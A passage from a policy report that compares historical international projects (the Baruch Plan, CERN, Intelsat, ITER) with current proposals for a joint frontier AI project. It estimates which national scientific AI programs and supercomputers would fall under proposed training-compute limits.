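States and companies could do the rest. Doctors and biologists could use radioactive tracers without restriction, and universities could run small research reactors that held too little material for a bomb. The consultants also considered large power reactors safe, though they called this case more marginal. It depended on denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another isotope that spoils it for weapons but leaves it usable as fuel. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so separating them would take a plant like the huge wartime one at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The consultants estimated that a government that seized one power reactor's fuel might need two or three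 years to make a few bombs.

The safe activities would still have depended on the authority, because only it could make the fuel. A laboratory that used a joint frontier project's models for its own research would depend on the project in much the same way.

The consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They wanted the proposed authority to do its own research so that it would know when to move the line. The first revision came within two weeks. On 9 April 1946, in a press release on the report, the Department of State (1946) published a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and another of the consultants, Charles Thomas. They wrote that a country would need one to three years to build and use a separation plant, but that a country that already had a plant running could produce a significant number of bombs within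 months. They said denaturing could add flexibility to a system of controls but could not make the world safe by itself. Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had shown that it worked in practice.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the American proposal to the United Nations, kept the division between safe and dangerous work but gave the international authority more control over the safe part. States could do research, run small reactors and produce some power, but only under the authority's license and inspection. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to the authority as far as its work required. Baruch also told the delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing.

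On mining, however, Baruch proposed less international control than the consultants had. They wanted the authority to run the mines, but one of Baruch's advisers, a mining engineer, thought this impractical, and mining executives lobbied against it. Baruch proposed only that the authority hold "dominion" over uranium, with arrangements that could differ from one deposit to another. Commercial interests had thus helped reduce the authority's proposed role before negotiations began.

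The United States proposed to give up its bombs in stages, once controls were working, but the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a treaty that first banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months, with controls to follow. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because foreign managers would interfere in his country's internal affairs. He would accept periodic inspections but not permanent inspectors. Baruch also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishing violators, but the Soviet Union refused to give it up.

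Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission approved a report based largely on the American plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued until November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

Historians can't say whether any plan would have succeeded. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Wu also blames the American side, which gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept and never defined the conditions for giving up its own bombs. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on those bombs. American estimates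 of how long the Soviet Union would take to build its own ranged from 5 to 25 years, so officials thought they had time to insist on their terms. The consultants had been more realistic, writing in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the American monopoly would end anyway and that international control would only end it sooner.

The safe list played little part in the failure. Gromyko objected to the authority itself, and a longer list would not have reassured him. This suggests that a generous exemption for science would make a treaty on a joint frontier project less burdensome but wouldn't persuade a government that rejected the central monopoly.

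States run their own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check most of them for diversion of nuclear material to weapons. States eventually accepted this arrangement, which the consultants had thought hopeless.

### CERN: shared accelerators, no monopoly

The European governments that founded CERN avoided the problem of dangerous work by excluding it. Their convention of July 1953 limits the organization to "pure scientific and fundamental" nuclear research and closely related work. It bars work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. The twelve founding members included Britain, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1952, and France, which would test one in 1960. Neither had to tell CERN anything about its weapons. The convention provides for members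 to exchange scientific information, but each may withhold anything it thinks would harm its security if released.

CERN's member states pooled money, staff and two particle accelerators, but kept national laboratories such as Harwell in Britain and Saclay in France. Members could also build accelerators that competed with CERN's, and several did. Britain opened the Nimrod accelerator in the 1960s. West Germany founded the DESY laboratory in Hamburg in 1959, and twenty years later physicists there found the first direct evidence of the gluon, the particle that binds quarks together.

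The CERN convention had not stopped governments from running their own accelerators, but as the machines grew, governments could no longer pay for both a national one and a share of CERN's. Britain closed Nimrod in 1978 and built a neutron source on the site for studying materials. DESY shut down its last particle collider in 2007 and now works largely with X-rays. The national laboratories survived but stopped competing for the highest energies.

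CERN's exclusion of military work has held for more than seventy years. The rule was easy to keep because particle physics at CERN's energies has little use in weapons and almost no commercial value. Few branches of scientific AI have so little military or commercial use. A government that shared a model for designing molecules, for example, would have to consider its use in making poisons as well as drugs, and the effect on its own pharmaceutical companies.

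### Intelsat: one system, with exceptions

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for AI alongside CERN, partly because satellites were commercially valuable from the beginning. The paper doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model. The United States led the founding of Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements that gave it 60.1% of the votes. The permanent agreement, signed in 1971 and in force from February 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

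Intelsat owned the satellites and the equipment to control them, while members could own the ground stations that sent and received signals. Companies built the satellites under contract. Every user paid the same rate for the same type of service, so a poor country with little traffic paid no more per call than the United States.

The preamble to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) declares the aim of "a single global commercial telecommunications satellite system". American negotiators wanted members to promise not to use any other satellites for international public services, but France and others wanted regional systems. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986), these countries feared losing control over communications and thought too many of Intelsat's contracts went to American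 companies. The United States had weakened its case by planning separate satellites for domestic use.

As a compromise, Article XIV set different duties for four kinds of separate system. The table follows the text of *Article XIV* published by JAXA, the Japanese space agency.

| Separate system | What the member had to do first | What Intelsat would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Consult the Board of Governors, which represented the larger investors and groups of smaller ones | Interference with Intelsat's radio frequencies and orbital positions |
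| International public services | Give all relevant information to the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote, and consult it | Interference, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and whether members could still have direct links through Intelsat |
| Specialized services, domestic or international | Give all relevant information to the Assembly | Interference |
| Systems solely for national security | Nothing | Nothing, because the agreement did not apply |

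Public services meant telephone calls, telegrams, data and television relayed between ground stations. Specialized services included navigation, weather observation, space research and broadcasts that households received directly. The agreement treated calls between parts of one country separated by the high seas, such as Hawaii and California, as international.

Members had to consult Intelsat about separate international systems, but Intelsat had only six months to respond and could only issue recommendations. Schwartz reports that Intelsat, the United States and the companies that wanted to compete with Intelsat all agreed that these recommendations didn't bind members. The United States held that a member that had consulted in good faith could go ahead even after a negative finding. Other members could in theory take a dispute to arbitration or expel the offender, but Schwartz thought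 they were unlikely to expel the United States because this would have damaged Intelsat as well.

National security was the clearest exception, but governments also used Intelsat for defense. In the 1980s the US Defense Department was the largest American user of Intelsat's satellites, even though it had its own advanced military network. A national exemption doesn't stop a government from using the shared system when convenient.

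### How Intelsat's competitors grew

By 1986 members had put six international systems through the consultation. They included one for ships, a European network that 22 countries proposed in 1979, Indonesia's Palapa system for Southeast Asia and Arabsat for the Arab states. Each time, Intelsat found that the new system would not do it significant economic harm, usually because Intelsat would not have carried the traffic anyway. Telephone cables already covered the short distances within Europe, and cables would have carried most of Arabsat's traffic. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but each approval gave members one more alternative to Intelsat. Schwartz describes the criteria as confused because Intelsat had developed them case by case.

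The United States had been the strongest supporter of a single system, but in November 1984, after five American companies had applied to run separate international satellites, President Reagan decided that the national interest required them. The government tried to protect Intelsat's main business by forbidding the newcomers to connect to public telephone networks. They could sell or lease capacity to large customers, such as a company that wanted a private network between its offices. According to a legal document that JAXA reproduces, American officials admitted that no such rule could be "air-tight" but expected foreign telephone authorities to help enforce it.

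According to Forethought, Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. In the 1990s it lost much of its telephone traffic to fiber-optic cables, which Article XIV didn't cover. Uniform pricing made competing more expensive, because Intelsat couldn't cut its rates for rich countries without also cutting them for poor ones. Members privatized it in 2001 but kept a small treaty organization, ITSO, to see that the company continued to serve the public. In *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), ITSO's head complained that the company had set its own payments to the organization and paid far less than it owed.

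The Article XIV procedure lasted, but it did little to preserve the single system the members said they wanted. It delayed competitors and made them share information. Governments would probably find similar duties in a joint frontier project easy to accept, because such duties would restrict them little.

### ITER and its members' fusion programs

The members of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, never tried to create a monopoly. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and each of the others about 9%. ITER is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into its fuel.

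Most ITER members contribute mainly parts rather than money, and they make the parts at home. Six of them produced superconductor for the same set of magnets. This is an inefficient way to build a machine, but it gave each country's industry experience that the country could use in its own program. The members also license inventions made in the project to one another for publicly funded fusion research. Under the ITER agreement, they may use anything they make or receive through the project only for peaceful purposes, but they can freely use technology they develop independently.

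ITER's managers once planned to produce the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2025, but in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel to 2039. Some members hope to reach that stage first. China is building a smaller experimental reactor, BEST, in Hefei and plans to finish it in 2027. In the United States, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company with the Genesis award, has aimed to start its SPARC device in the same year. SPARC uses newer superconductors that produce stronger magnetic fields, so it can be much smaller than ITER. ITER's members settled its design before companies could make these materials in quantity, and changing it would have meant renegotiating who supplied what. Britain, which had belonged to ITER through the EU, decided in 2023 not to rejoin and is planning its own prototype power plant for 2040.

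ITER's members can run their own fusion programs without breaking the agreement. The project's delays would have mattered far more if they had closed those programs to join it. Their separate work gives them another way to pursue fusion, and national laboratories could make the same argument for keeping some AI development under national control. Supporters of an international monopoly on frontier AI would reply that a second fusion machine endangers nobody, and that they want the monopoly because they think a single reckless developer could endanger people.

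### What carries over to scientific AI

The treatment of military work is the part most likely to carry over to an international AI project. CERN, Intelsat and ITER all left military work to their members, and the Baruch Plan, which would have taken it away from them, failed. Lessons for civilian science are harder to draw, because neither CERN nor ITER barred its members from anything comparable to training a large model.

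The atomic consultants' test still helps sort models. AlphaFold resembles a radioactive tracer, because no minor change would turn it into a general-purpose model. ScienceOne, the Chinese Academy's system, is more like a power reactor running on denatured fuel, because it contains a general model from Alibaba that someone could retrain for another purpose. The consultants also asked how much material a reactor held, and treated small amounts as safe whatever their quality. A compute threshold works similarly, because retraining a small model can change its purpose but can't easily make it as capable as the largest ones.

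The consultants thought a country would need years and a conspicuous factory to turn reactor fuel into bombs. A laboratory, by contrast, could retrain a scientific model in days or weeks on computers it already uses for other work, and outsiders might not notice. An exemption based on a model's purpose would therefore give much less warning than one based on a reactor's design.

Software is also easy to copy. The atomic authority could have leased fuel to a country and taken it back, and a ground station can find a satellite in orbit. Inspectors who shut down a national AI program could remove its chips, but they couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

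AI models also do not interfere with one another as satellites do. Intelsat's members had to consult about domestic and specialized systems because of interference, which the newcomers wanted to avoid as much as Intelsat did. A government that trains a climate model at home gains nothing comparable by telling an international project about it, so members would have to agree to a duty to report such models for safety alone.

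CERN has to ration time on its accelerators, whereas a frontier project could give every national laboratory a copy of its model. But a copy provided for fusion research could also be used for anything else the model can do, so the project might prefer to keep the weights and let laboratories use the model remotely. Even then, a laboratory could train a smaller model on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. The atomic consultants didn't face this problem, since a country couldn't make uranium by using someone else's reactor.

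## What the proposals for a joint frontier project would allow outside it

The proposals for a joint frontier project are cruder than the plans of the atomic planners of 1946, who described the work that states could keep, or the rules of Intelsat's members, who wrote separate duties for each kind of satellite system. Most of the proposals set a limit on training compute, leave alone whatever falls below it and forbid the rest, with few exceptions. How much national scientific AI they would permit depends on the size of the limit and on details that their supporters mention only briefly.

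### MAGIC and its single limit

Hausenloy and colleagues expect narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, to continue unaffected outside their proposed consortium, MAGIC. They are guessing that these systems will stay under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since their rule has no exemption for narrow systems that exceed it.

A footnote in the MAGIC paper sketches a softer version, in which national governments would monitor and audit any training run above a lower "Frontier Threshold", and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. The paper doesn't give figures for either threshold. Another footnote mentions a "compute bank" that would let outsiders use MAGIC's computers remotely under MAGIC's monitoring. A national laboratory might be able to train a large scientific model that way, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

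The MAGIC proposal does not mention state laboratories or military AI. It cites the US military only as evidence that a large project can maintain secrecy. Since only MAGIC could train above the limit, the ban would presumably apply to Los Alamos as well as OpenAI.

It would be harder to enforce at Los Alamos, however. The plan relies on cloud-computing companies to refuse illegal runs, but a national laboratory with its own supercomputer doesn't need a cloud provider. For such machines, the plan falls back on member states checking one another and on a possible directory of chips, so the checks would be weakest where the government was the developer.

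MAGIC would also affect the laboratories by requiring its scientists to sign non-compete clauses, which would keep them from working on similar AI projects after they left. A physicist whom Argonne sent to MAGIC for two years might then be unable to work on Argonne's own large models.

### Miotti's two thresholds

*Taking control* (Miotti 2025) develops the same plan. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, prepared it for Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, although the current version is dated September 2025. He keeps 10²⁴ FLOP as the "moratorium threshold" and MAGIC as the only exception to it.

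He also proposes a lower "danger threshold", again without a figure. A developer who wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would first have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. The regulator could be national, but MAGIC would have to certify it. MAGIC would have no authority over models below the danger threshold.

National programs might struggle to use the room that the middle band appears to leave them. Miotti's examples of good evidence include showing how a model reaches its conclusions, that it can't deceive people on its own, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He concedes that experts don't yet know how to prove such things. A protein model would easily pass the deception test because it doesn't converse with people, but its developers might be unable to explain how it reaches its conclusions.

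Miotti writes about companies throughout and doesn't mention state laboratories or armed forces. A treaty he drafted separately, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is clearer about state laboratories. Each state would agree not to develop AI above the moratorium threshold, which must include development in its own laboratories. The treaty doesn't contain the exception for MAGIC.

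One critic thinks MAGIC shouldn't be the only project allowed to exceed the limit. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is harmless, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If exceeding it is dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too. Supporters could answer that MAGIC would move more slowly and have better security than a government in a race. That answer depends on how well MAGIC is run and wouldn't satisfy people who think nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

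### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan for a joint project is the note by the philosopher William MacAskill that Forethought published in January 2026. He borrows the satellite organization's system of votes in proportion to investment. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to AI chip production. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but wouldn't be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join later.

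The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that obeyed the limit would share another 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies wouldn't get votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement.

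The note describes the ban on outside training in three ways. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. In a later table, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", which could still allow a model for physics. The draft treaty allows members to train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves the run and can check that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

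The treaty's wording would favor the United States. Its list of major decisions includes deploying a model, publishing its weights and enforcing the rules, but not approving an outside run, so approval would seem to need only a simple majority. The United States could approve a large run by its own Department of Energy, while Japan would need US consent for one at RIKEN. If other members complained that the department had broken the conditions, the United States could block enforcement, which needs a two-thirds majority.

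A model of proteins or plasmas would easily pass the check on automating AI research. Passing would be harder for the models behind laboratory agents, which write code and design experiments, and harder still for the "self-improving" models that the department has asked companies about.

The draft has no clause on scientific AI, state laboratories or national military programs. Its aim of preventing "destructive or destabilising applications" applies to the project's own work. Its closest equivalent to a military rule is that non-members would lose their benefits if they launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. A military model below 10²⁷ FLOP would be legal, whatever its purpose.

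Two other provisions would affect the laboratories more than the ban. The project would encrypt its models' weights and divide the pieces among the founders, so Los Alamos could not simply install a copy on a classified network as it did with OpenAI's o3. The listed benefits of membership also include the ability to buy chips at least as good as the H100. A country outside the project might keep its scientific programs but be unable to replace their computers.

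MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

### A halt without a joint project

The most detailed rules for scientific AI are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to frontier development, possibly for decades, rather than start a joint project now. The plan includes a closely monitored international project only as one possible condition for ending the halt.

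They set several limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand in its code, data and plans and wait for approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

The agreement explicitly permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modeling. This is the clearest protection for science in any of the texts, but it is in the article on restricted research, and the article on training has no matching exemption. As in the draft treaty that accompanies the book, a climate model above the limit would need a special exemption. Under the agreement, the head of its technical body would grant the exemption, and the United States or China could veto it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026)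 gives only "narrow safety or medical purposes" as examples.

The middle band would cause a weapons laboratory the most difficulty. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and give written approval before a run began. The technical body's staff could examine the training data under supervision but couldn't copy or remove it. Scher and colleagues say these precautions should protect classified data, among other things. Even so, a Chinese inspector would have to approve an American weapons model at Sandia, and the technical body could refuse the run if it didn't have sufficient access to the data. These rules would apply to fairly modest models, since sixteen H100 chips can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

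The draft does not exempt military computers, but sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Its commentary admits that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that different rules for different sites could seem unfair.

The research restrictions would also affect some civilian programs. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training across many sites that could help someone avoid inspection. RAISE's second pillar, which funds research on AI itself, would need review, and Japan's work with Nvidia on Fugaku NEXT might too. The weapons laboratories' federated training of Chandler could also draw scrutiny, because it shows how to train one model at several sites.

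| Proposal | Limit on outside training | Narrow or scientific AI | State laboratories | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected to be unaffected, with no exemption | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation above a lower threshold that has no figure | No exemption | Not mentioned, though his separate treaty binds states | Not mentioned |
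| Forethought | 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No clause on national programs |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²² | Research encouraged, larger runs only by special authorization | Bound like everyone else | No exemption, but adapted inspections |

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a later version under the same title in July 2026. They still say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

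### How much computing a laboratory could do

To see which programs these limits would catch, it helps to calculate how much training a government machine can do:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It runs them at 35% utilization for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

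100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first two inputs match Solstice, a machine that the Department of Energy announced in October 2025 and is building at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle. It is due to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each of which performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. The other two inputs are assumptions. A utilization of 35% is cautious for a well-run training job, but 90 days is generous, because many research teams share the department's supercomputers and few would get a whole machine for three months.

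Based on published estimates, this would be a frontier training run by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, the first being GPT-4. Epoch AI, the research institute whose database supplies these estimates, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies seldom publish the training compute of their newest models, which may well have used more.

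Solstice could therefore train a model somewhat larger, by this measure, than Grok 4 without exceeding the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. It would cross 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three hours and 10²⁷ FLOP after about 132 days.

The answer also depends on how the rules count operations. Blackwell chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use, as on 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same 90 days would produce about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either all operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The Forethought draft doesn't define a FLOP, so a laboratory and an inspector could disagree about whether this run was legal.

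The weapons laboratories already have large machines. Venado, the classified computer at Los Alamos, has 2,560 chips roughly as fast as the H100. On the same assumptions, it could perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. It would pass 10²⁴ in 13 days but need about 36 years to reach 10²⁷. El Capitan at Livermore has about 44,500 AMD chips of similar speed and could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Both estimates are probably high, because the laboratories use these machines mainly for simulations and for running finished models.

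### Which programs each limit would catch

Some scientific AI models are already close to the lower limit. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, learned from billions of protein sequences and can propose new proteins. The company reports using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its largest version, 7% over the limit.

The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on DNA from organisms across all branches of life. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six FLOP per parameter per letter. They used more than 2,000 H100s, so Los Alamos could train a similar model on Venado in about a month.

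Arcee and the Department of Energy haven't published the training compute of Genesis-Science-1, but Arcee's earlier model Trinity Large offers a rough guide. It uses about 13 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a successor of similar size would also take slightly over 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model or machine | Training compute in FLOP | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
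|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1, scientific training only | 3 × 10²³ | Under | Under |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Over | Under |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Not published | Probably over | Almost certainly under |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Over | Under |
| Venado, 90 days | 7 × 10²⁴ | Over | Under |
| EFAI's planned computing time, one year | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Over | Under |
| El Capitan, 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Over | Under |
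| Solstice, 90 days | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | Over | Under, until day 132 |

The figure for EFAI, the new European frontier laboratory, assumes that its chips match the H100 and that it uses its whole yearly allowance on one model.

Most national projects are far too small to appear in this table. A typical Genesis grant would not pay for a run near 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither would most of the RAISE networks' budgets. A few ambitious biology models, and probably GS1, would exceed the lower limit. These are the programs officials like to present as flagships. The proposals' supporters say they want to protect this sort of work, so they would have to either raise the limit or write the exemption that the MAGIC paper lacks.

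Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on an Alibaba model. If that model existed before an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, the laboratory's scientific training would count as further training and use about three times the 10²³ limit. Laboratories could still adapt existing models to their own fields with small or medium amounts of data, since the limit would allow about 31 hours of training on Venado.

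No scientific model with a published compute figure comes near 10²⁷ FLOP, so under that limit the Genesis laboratories, the Chinese Academy and the European networks could continue as they are. A government could also train a frontier model of 2025's size, which makes Forethought's monopoly much weaker than MAGIC's. The project might lower its limit, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the limit fell at the same rate, it would reach 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and ESM3 would again exceed it.

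### Rules about machines

A limit on training runs would restrict how a laboratory uses its computer, while a limit on machines would apply to any computer above a set capability, however it is used. Solstice would break no limit on runs if scientists used it to train a thousand small models or only to run climate simulations, but it would be subject to a limit on machines from the day it opened.

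Scher and colleagues would limit training runs and also require every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Their examples of what this covers include "every supercomputer". Venado has 160 times as many chips as the threshold, and MIRI compares 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000, to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A materials institute that had never trained a model above 10²² FLOP might therefore have to register its computer or move it to a larger center and use it remotely. Its government would have 120 days to list all such machines, and inspectors would need to be able to reach each one within about 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

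Owners would keep their machines but lose some control over them. Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips, since training depends more on fast connections than everyday use does. They could also limit which number formats the chips use, to tell AI from other work. This might suit traditional simulations, which usually need high-precision numbers, but it would hinder the surrogate models that laboratories increasingly run alongside simulations. If inspectors couldn't verify what a machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

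A limit on training runs would hardly affect a weapons laboratory that runs warhead simulations on El Capitan and trains only small models, but a limit on machines would bring foreign monitoring to one of the most secret computers in the United States.

Limits on runs are still difficult to enforce without monitoring machines. An inspector would need Solstice's logs, or measurements of its chips and network, to tell whether it was on day 131 or day 133 of a training run, or whether it was running one large job or many small ones. Limits on machines have gaps too, because a developer could spread a run across many small clusters. The figure of 16 H100s is a compromise, since a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller ones would be harder for inspectors to find.

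A government could also control who gets chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the United States alone and suggests that the president might take most of the necessary computing power under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct supplies needed for national defense. Companies would then be unable to train frontier models even if no law forbade it, though she notes that this use of the act is contested. National laboratories, as government institutions, would probably still have chips.

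The United States has already tried combining both kinds of rule in a milder form. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which Solstice would exceed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because officials worried that such models could help people design pathogens. ESM3 and Evo 2 were both well above that threshold.

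## Would governments keep scientific AI national, and what would follow

Proposals for a joint project show what their supporters would permit outside it, but governments would decide how much to put into it. Governments' existing programs are the best guide to that decision, and the three largest differ in ways that would matter in a negotiation. The European column below covers the EU's pooled programs but not those that member states run alone.

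| | United States (Genesis Mission) | China (several state programs) | European Union (RAISE and EuroHPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Technological dominance, and double the research productivity within a decade | Self-reliance and a leading position in science | Less dependence on foreign technology |
| Who controls the models | Laboratories control their domain-specific models, companies most of the frontier models | State institutes, which publish many of the weights | The universities and institutes that train them |
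| Who holds the data | National laboratories, other federal agencies and companies | Institutes and hospitals, under state export rules | Individual laboratories |
| Openness to foreigners | Allies, with Japan the only partner country so far | Anyone can download many of the models, but the state restricts the data | Associated countries take part, and foreign companies can supply equipment |
| Dependence on frontier companies | High, on American companies | Moderate, through Alibaba's open-weight models | High, mostly on American companies |
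| Link to weapons work | Direct, since the weapons laboratories take part | Largely unknown | Very small, since member states run their own military research |

The United States and China have also chosen many of the same fields. In the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump told the Department of Energy to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. China's legislature approved the country's new Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and the plan guides other Chinese policies. Its priorities include semiconductors, advanced materials, biotechnology, AI and fusion, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *15th Five Year Plan* (2026). So the sciences where the two governments most want AI's help are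 largely those in which they compete.

### Why governments would insist on national control

Security is the best argument for national control, but it applies to less scientific AI than the other arguments do. The American weapons laboratories train models on data that US law forbids the government to give to an international body, and no other nuclear power is likely to share more.

Officials also make a broader security argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is an argument for keeping frontier models away from China. It has little to do with models of plasma or distant galaxies, but a government could stretch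 it to cover much of biology.

Industrial advantage gives governments a reason to keep far more scientific AI national. Gil said the United States spends $1 trillion a year on research and development, and that Genesis should double what the country gets for it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Teams that win Genesis money typically own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. A company that develops a better magnet with Argonne can therefore hope to profit from it. If an international body owned the magnet, or rivals in other member states could license it, the company would have less reason to contribute its data and engineers. The department can't easily do without such companies, which Wilkinson describes as partners it has "leaned heavily on".

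Data law could block a transfer even if a government wanted one. American rules protect weapons data, Chinese rules protect genomes, and EuroHPC will require gigafactories to keep their operating data inside the EU. Data are also useful in bargaining. Trump's order describes the federal government's scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world, and a negotiator would expect a lot in return for them. But these laws apply mostly to data and much less to models. A laboratory could usually give a joint project a model of ocean currents that it had trained on published measurements without breaking these laws.

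In principle, past spending is the weakest reason to keep a program national, because the money is gone whether or not the program continues. But it matters politically because it creates supporters who would resist a transfer. Genesis has projects in all 50 states, so every US senator represents somebody with a grant. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "a decade-long endeavor" and that it needed Congress to adopt it as its own. If he persuades Congress to do that, lawmakers will be more inclined to keep the program national.

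China has spread its investment even more widely. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that research laboratories across the country have been building language models and computing clusters for fields from climate science to astrophysics. Beijing's city government alone has set 18 tasks for 2026 to 2028, including autonomous laboratories and AI upgrades for scientific instruments, according to its *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research* (2026).

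### Why governments would share

Cost is the main reason to share. If current trends continue, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, according to Forethought. The Senate committee's draft would cap the Department of Energy's 2027 spending on Genesis at less than 1/2,000 of that. The trend may well end before then, but Genesis already has too little money to train frontier models without companies.

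But most scientific models cost a tiny fraction of that, so a government has little financial reason to share a model of battery materials. Cost matters more for supercomputers and large experiments, which governments already share.

Japan's partnership with the United States is the best evidence that industrial rivalry needn't prevent sharing between allies. The two countries compete in materials and biotechnology, yet their partnership covers both. Takehiko Matsuo, a vice minister at Japan's industry ministry, told DOE that next-generation computing required close US-Japanese collaboration, and that Japan would contribute to Genesis "as a trusted partner". But the two governments agreed on the subjects before they had agreed on the data, which are harder to share.

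In Europe, 18 governments joined a common purchase of computing time while keeping about 90% of public research money under national control. They could do this because they already shared a budget, laws and a court to settle disputes. A project that included the United States, Japan and perhaps China would start with none of these.

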